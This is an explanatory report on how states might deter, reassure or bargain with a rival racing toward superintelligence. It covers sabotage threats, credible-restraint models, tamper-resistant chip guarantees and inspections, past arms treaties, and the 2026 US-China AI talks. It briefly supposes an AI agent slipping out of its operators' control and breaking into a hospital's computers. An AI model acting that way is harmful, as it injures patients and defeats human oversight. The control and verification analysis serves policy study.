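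Middle powers have good reason to fear an uncontrolled superintelligence, wherever it comes from, but most could not carry out a threat of sabotage for long. Germany or South Korea might manage a cyberattack on an American data centre, but both depend too heavily on the United States to threaten it easily. France and Britain have less to fear from an outright attack because they have nuclear weapons, but a threat to use those weapons over an American training run would hardly be believable.

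A few middle powers could slow a project without attacking it. The Netherlands could withhold the machines that print advanced chips, and a country that hosts a foreign data centre could cut off its power. Both steps would invite economic retaliation, though a host would be acting on its own territory and would not need to harm anyone. An embargo would do little to a project that already has its chips, and power cuts by foreign hosts would not affect most American-controlled computing power, which is in the United States.

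## Can restraint and reassurance reduce the wish to build?

Governments could try to make a rival's success less frightening instead of threatening sabotage. If a leading state could convince others that it would leave them alone even if it won, they would have less reason to attack its AI programme or build their own.

In the formula from the section on nuclear weapons, reassurance lowers T, the security value of the capability. The strong state without a patron gained 60 in security and 20 in money and prestige, at a cost and risk of 60. If reassurance removed at least a third of the security value, the state would no longer build. But reassurance does not affect the gain in money and prestige, so it would do little to stop a company or government that builds mainly for profit.

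### Why a rival would doubt the promise

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could persuade its adversaries that it would never use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival. They doubt that AI will provide such an advantage, but a rival that expects the United States to gain one might attack anyway.

The promise has the commitment problem described earlier, because a penalty that would hurt the United States today might matter little once AI had made it much richer and stronger. American intentions could also change if voters elect a more aggressive president, or if a peaceful one becomes more ambitious once domination looks easy.

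A simplified version of Patell and Guest's model shows how much risk of American domination a rival will tolerate before it attacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rival loses 20 if it attacks the American programme, and 100 if it waits and the United States later dominates it. If an attack is sure to work, the rival attacks when it thinks the chance of domination is above 20%.

| What the rival believes | Chance that the US gains the advantage | Chance that it would then dominate the rival | Overall chance | Decision |
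|---|---|---|---|---|
| American success is certain, no reassurance | 100% | 60% | 60% | Attack |
| American success is certain, some reassurance | 100% | 30% | 30% | Attack |
| American success is uncertain, no reassurance | 50% | 60% | 30% | Attack |
| American success is uncertain, some reassurance | 50% | 30% | 15% | Refrain |

The same reassurance prevents an attack only when the rival is unsure that the United States will gain the advantage. Patell and Guest consider this uncertainty realistic, so they are more hopeful about restraint than the worst case suggests. A rival that expects to catch up also needs the promise to last only until it does. But if AI progress makes an American advantage look more likely, promises that are enough to prevent an attack this year may not be enough later.

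### Making a broken promise expensive

A state can make a promise more believable by accepting a cost. Patell and Guest compare four ways to do this.

| Method | When the state pays | Example | Could it make restraint credible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that puts its reputation at risk | Yes, if the penalty exceeds the gain from domination |
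| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Spending money to show good faith | No |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Upkeep of a foreign base | No |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost if it keeps the promise | Assets that a third party holds | Yes, if the assets are valuable enough |

Suppose the United States would lose 20 units of value in a war, and dominating its rivals would be worth 80 to an aggressive American government but nothing to a peaceful one. A peaceful government would give up as much as 20 to avoid an attack. An aggressive one would give up as much as 100, because avoiding the attack would also preserve its chance to dominate. An aggressive government would therefore make any sacrifice that a peaceful one would, so rivals can't identify a peaceful government by a sacrifice that stays the same whatever the government does later.

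A penalty of 80 for breaking the promise would restrain even the aggressive government, so rivals would not need to know which kind of government they faced. But damage to America's reputation is unlikely to be that large a penalty. Voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries could do little to punish a state that dominated them. Patell and Guest consider reducible costs among the more promising methods because these costs put something concrete at stake.

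### Steps the United States could take now

American diplomats could give assurances in private, but these would carry little weight because they are easy to give insincerely. Regular meetings would help somewhat more, because officials could renew the assurances as governments changed and find out whether their rivals believed them.

Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. This might have some value as a signal, but developers cannot reliably make models follow these documents, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply retrain it to ignore them.

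Congress could demand a say before the president launches a first strike, an attack meant to prevent or severely limit retaliation. Current law requires presidents to report military action within 48 hours and end hostilities after 60 days unless Congress approves them. But presidents have argued that some operations, such as the 2011 air strikes in Libya, are not "hostilities". A new law would also have to be worded to cover AI-run attacks, which might involve no soldiers and end within hours. A 2014 bill covered only combat by members of the armed forces that lasted more than a week.

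The Defense Department could also let more members of Congress see its most secret programmes when they involve weapons developed with AI. The president could appoint officials with a record of restraint. Patell and Guest think any one of these measures would probably not be enough, but several together might be.

However, most of these measures work only if the American government keeps following its own rules. A president willing to break one rule might break several, so adding more rules may reassure a rival less than one might expect. New rules for AI weapons could also make rivals think that such weapons are close, and so make them hurry.

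These proposals are mostly about the government, although companies build the leading models. Patell and Guest reply that the government could buy dangerous capabilities from the companies, and that rivals may see little difference between the government and the companies. They cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

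### Making domination harder

Some stronger measures would put something valuable outside American control. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it had little influence over and use them remotely. If the United States tried to dominate a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. But the United States might take them back by force, or might by then be so rich that it didn't mind losing them. The host would also need real control over the chips, which the Emirates may not have over Stargate UAE.

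Other measures would limit American weapons. "Active shields" would fire only after an enemy attacked, so the United States could not use them for a first strike. They would reassure a rival only if they made up most of the American arsenal, and either side might trick them into detecting a false attack or missing a real one. A missile that disabled itself over a rival's territory would be simpler, because it would only need to track its own location.

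An automatic penalty could cut power to important American data centres if the United States struck first. Under a similar mechanism in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, UN sanctions would return if a participant reported serious violations, unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this mechanism in 2025. A false alarm could be disastrous if the penalty disabled a country's defences, but an override could let an aggressive government escape the penalty.

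Patell and Guest think the United States would be very unlikely to accept such measures today, and they are not sure that it should. They also discuss AI systems with limits meant to prevent them from helping anyone dominate another country. Such a system might still discover a material that made a new weapon possible, or help build a successor without the same limits. The United States would also have to convince rivals that all its powerful systems had these limits and that it had no secret systems, perhaps by letting them track much of its computing power.

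### Guarantees built into chips

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would let the chips themselves provide some of this evidence. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a study for ARIA, a British government research agency, describe how countries could use them for international agreements. The system would work roughly like this:

1. A manufacturer seals each AI chip in a tamper-resistant case with a small security chip, the guarantee processor.
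2. Countries agree on what they want to check or forbid, and the processor receives those rules.
3. The processor monitors the AI chip. Depending on the agreement, it provides evidence that the chip has followed the rules or stops work that would break them.
4. If someone tries to open or alter the device, it disables itself.

Countries could use these chips to check that a data centre followed agreed safety rules when training and testing models. Patell and Guest add that the chips could prevent AI systems from having abilities especially useful for domination, or preserve a balance of power when one country would otherwise pull ahead.

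Rivals would first have to trust the processor's design. Many experts suspect that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened an encryption standard, and China would fear a similar deliberate weakness in an American processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rivals could design the processor together, or that each side could make its own, with every device containing both processors and locking if their outputs differed. They suggest that using two processors could raise the cost of the security features from, say, 5% to 10% of the chip's price.

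Inspectors would also need to watch the factories and test some of the finished devices. If they thoroughly tested one device in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one compromised device if there were 1,000 in the batch. The same formula gives about 10% for 100 compromised devices and over 99% for 5,000. Since frontier training needs many thousands of chips, this test could be good at catching large-scale cheating. It would be much worse at preventing theft, because one compromised device may be enough to copy a model out of the system.

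Nobody has yet built a complete system that rival governments trust. Companies already sell security chips and tamper-resistant hardware, but Aarne and Petrie expect commercial designs to be too weak for this purpose, and the protective case may need an entirely new design. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology needed could take several years to develop.

Existing chips would remain a problem after that. If the world's stock of AI compute kept tripling every year, as it did in 2025, and every new chip had a guarantee processor, the older chips would provide only a ninth of the total after two years. But they would still be enough to train models like today's. Countries would have to register these chips, and intelligence agencies would have to look for hidden ones.

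### Preparing for a rival's lead

A state could worry less about whether a rival keeps its promises if it could withstand the rival's lead. Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy calls for a more resilient AI industry and ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing AI-enabled forces. Its main aim is to avoid disaster and keep as many options open as possible, however AGI arrives. They don't present it as a way to win the race or to slow it down.

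In the example above, a rival attacked if it saw more than a 20% chance of being dominated, because it would lose 100 if that happened. If better defences cut that loss to 50, it would attack only if it saw more than a 40% chance. It would also lose less by coming second, so it would have less reason to race.

Michael Mazarr combines resilience with reassurance in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He wants the United States and China to promise formally not to attack each other's AI programmes, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of such attacks. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough, so he also wants the United States to improve its intelligence on AI progress, keep investing so that it does not fall decisively behind, and strengthen its defences. These would include better-protected infrastructure, stronger cybersecurity,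 disaster recovery plans, and enough spare capacity to keep working during an attack.

Mazarr expects AI progress to be gradual, which would give each side time to adapt. His strategy depends on this more than AGI Rideout does. If superintelligence came in a sudden leap, a state might not have time to build the defences it needed.

Both strategies could still encourage states to build. A state that wants to counter AI-enabled weapons probably needs strong AI of its own, and Mazarr tells the United States to keep up. A middle power might manage without a frontier programme if it had reliable access to good defensive models, but it would depend on its supplier to keep providing them.

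Rivals' reactions would also depend on what a country defends. Protecting hospitals, power grids and nuclear forces makes a country harder to dominate without threatening anyone. Hiding and fortifying data centres protects them from attack, but it also makes a bid for dominance harder to stop. A government that wants to reassure its rivals should therefore protect society first, or accept inspections of the data centres it fortifies.

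RAND's paper on national resilience gives governments a more selfish reason to prepare. If AI accidents and attacks become more common, countries that handle them well may gain an advantage over the others.

### Would a share of the benefits be enough?

A state that wants AI for economic reasons might give up its own programme for a share in someone else's. That share could be guaranteed access, part of the profits or a seat in a multinational project. In the race model discussed earlier, giving the second country a larger share reduced the gain from accelerating alone.

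The state with a doubtful patron had a 50% chance of losing its foreign model. It valued building its own at 60.5 and put the cost and risk at 60, so it built. If a seat in a joint project cut the chance of losing access to 20%, the value of building would fall to 56 and the state would not build. The seat would have to give it some protection against a cut-off, since a vote in the project is of little use if another government can switch off the model.

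Nuclear fuel provides a useful comparison. In 1975 Iran acquired a 10% interest in Eurodif, a French-led company that enriched uranium for several countries at a plant in France. Iran's new government cancelled its orders after the 1979 revolution, and when it later asked for uranium, France refused. Iranian officials have since cited the refusal to argue that Iran must enrich its own uranium.

In 1970, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to enrich uranium together. Their company, Urenco, still operates plants in all three countries, so none depends entirely on a plant abroad. Germany has never built a nuclear bomb, although American protection and pressure probably contributed more to that than Urenco did.

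Urenco also shows the danger of sharing technology. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, where they became the basis of its enrichment programme. An AI project would face the same difficulty, because a partner's share is most reliable if the partner holds a copy of the weights, has chips on its own territory and trains its own staff, but these would also help it start a separate programme.

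### When arms bargains have held

Past agreements give some idea of when states will keep a promise not to build or use something.

| Agreement | What a state gave up | What it got | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force 1970 | Nuclear weapons, if it did not already have them | Civilian nuclear technology, and the same promise from its neighbours | Nearly all members have kept it |
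| Biological Weapons Convention, in force 1975 | Biological weapons | The same promise from others | The Soviet Union secretly built up a huge programme |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | American and Soviet medium-range missiles on land | The same from the other side | They destroyed 2,692 missiles, and the treaty ended in 2019 |
| Agreed Framework, 1994 | North Korea's plutonium production | Fuel oil and a promise of two reactors | Collapsed in 2002–03, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006 |
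| Budapest Memorandum, 1994 | Soviet nuclear weapons in Ukraine | Promises to respect Ukraine's borders | Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022 |
| Iran nuclear agreement, 2015 | Most of Iran's enrichment | Relief from sanctions | The United States left in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 |

Inspections help explain some of these differences. The Biological Weapons Convention had none, while American and Soviet inspectors watched each other destroy missiles under the INF Treaty. But inspections did not save the Iran agreement. A new American president left it even though inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to its limits. Patell and Guest worry about this kind of change in intentions.

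It also matters whether a state can respond if the other side breaks its promise. Under the INF Treaty, either side could start building missiles again. Iran could expand its enrichment after the United States left their nuclear agreement. Ukraine had already sent its warheads to Russia and could not get them back when Russia broke its promise, though it might never have gained full control of them even if it had kept them.

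The Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived partly because most members had little need for a bomb or had an ally to protect them, so access to civilian technology does not explain all of their restraint. Sharing that technology can also help a state that still wants a weapon. India, which never joined the treaty, used a Canadian-supplied research reactor to make plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test.

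An AI bargain would probably last longest if partners received their benefits steadily, inspectors could check the main limits, and a partner that lost its benefits could resume its own work without being too far behind. The last condition may be the hardest to meet, because if the leader's AI is speeding up its own development, a partner that has waited two years may never catch up. Middle powers with reliable military protection are more likely to accept such a bargain than China, which would give up its best defence against an American lead.

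### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese officials discussed AI alongside trade shortly before their presidents met in Washington in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The two governments then agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the talks would take place by November.

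Beijing called its talks with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). The governments also had to be tactful about what to call the technology, because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". China's foreign ministry replied that it respected the American wording, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports.

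A communication channel between the United States and China for AI incidents could stop an accident from turning into a conflict. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, for example, American officials could explain that they had lost control of it. But InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek news report, notes that the White House gave no starting date for the channel. The governments had also not said which incidents would justify using it or what information they would share.

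Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI. The meeting lasted about an hour and left the dispute over chips unresolved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

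The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than a 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But "involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to approving a whole operation in advance.

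BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement, but "minimum guardrails" could mean either strict limits or another promise to talk. In late November it was still unclear whether the dialogue agreed on in September had taken place.

### Calls to slow down

On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate the pace of development, and that governments cooperate internationally. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Altman agreed that the industry should "pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk wrote, "Dario is right."

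Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

Outside evaluators could make a later agreement easier to check, because they would see research that a company normally keeps secret. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promised to train its next model more slowly, and competition still gives each a reason not to slow down alone.

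Weeks before he agreed to the talks with Beijing, Trump asked American AI companies not to slow down, so that the United States could stay ahead of China, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. The talks don't contradict that request, because two countries can warn each other about accidents while both develop AI as fast as they can.

Neither the dialogue nor the incident channel limits AI development, and the developers' promises to admit evaluators are voluntary. The November US chip rule is legally binding, but it restricts China's computing power and not America's, so it gives Beijing little reason to feel reassured.
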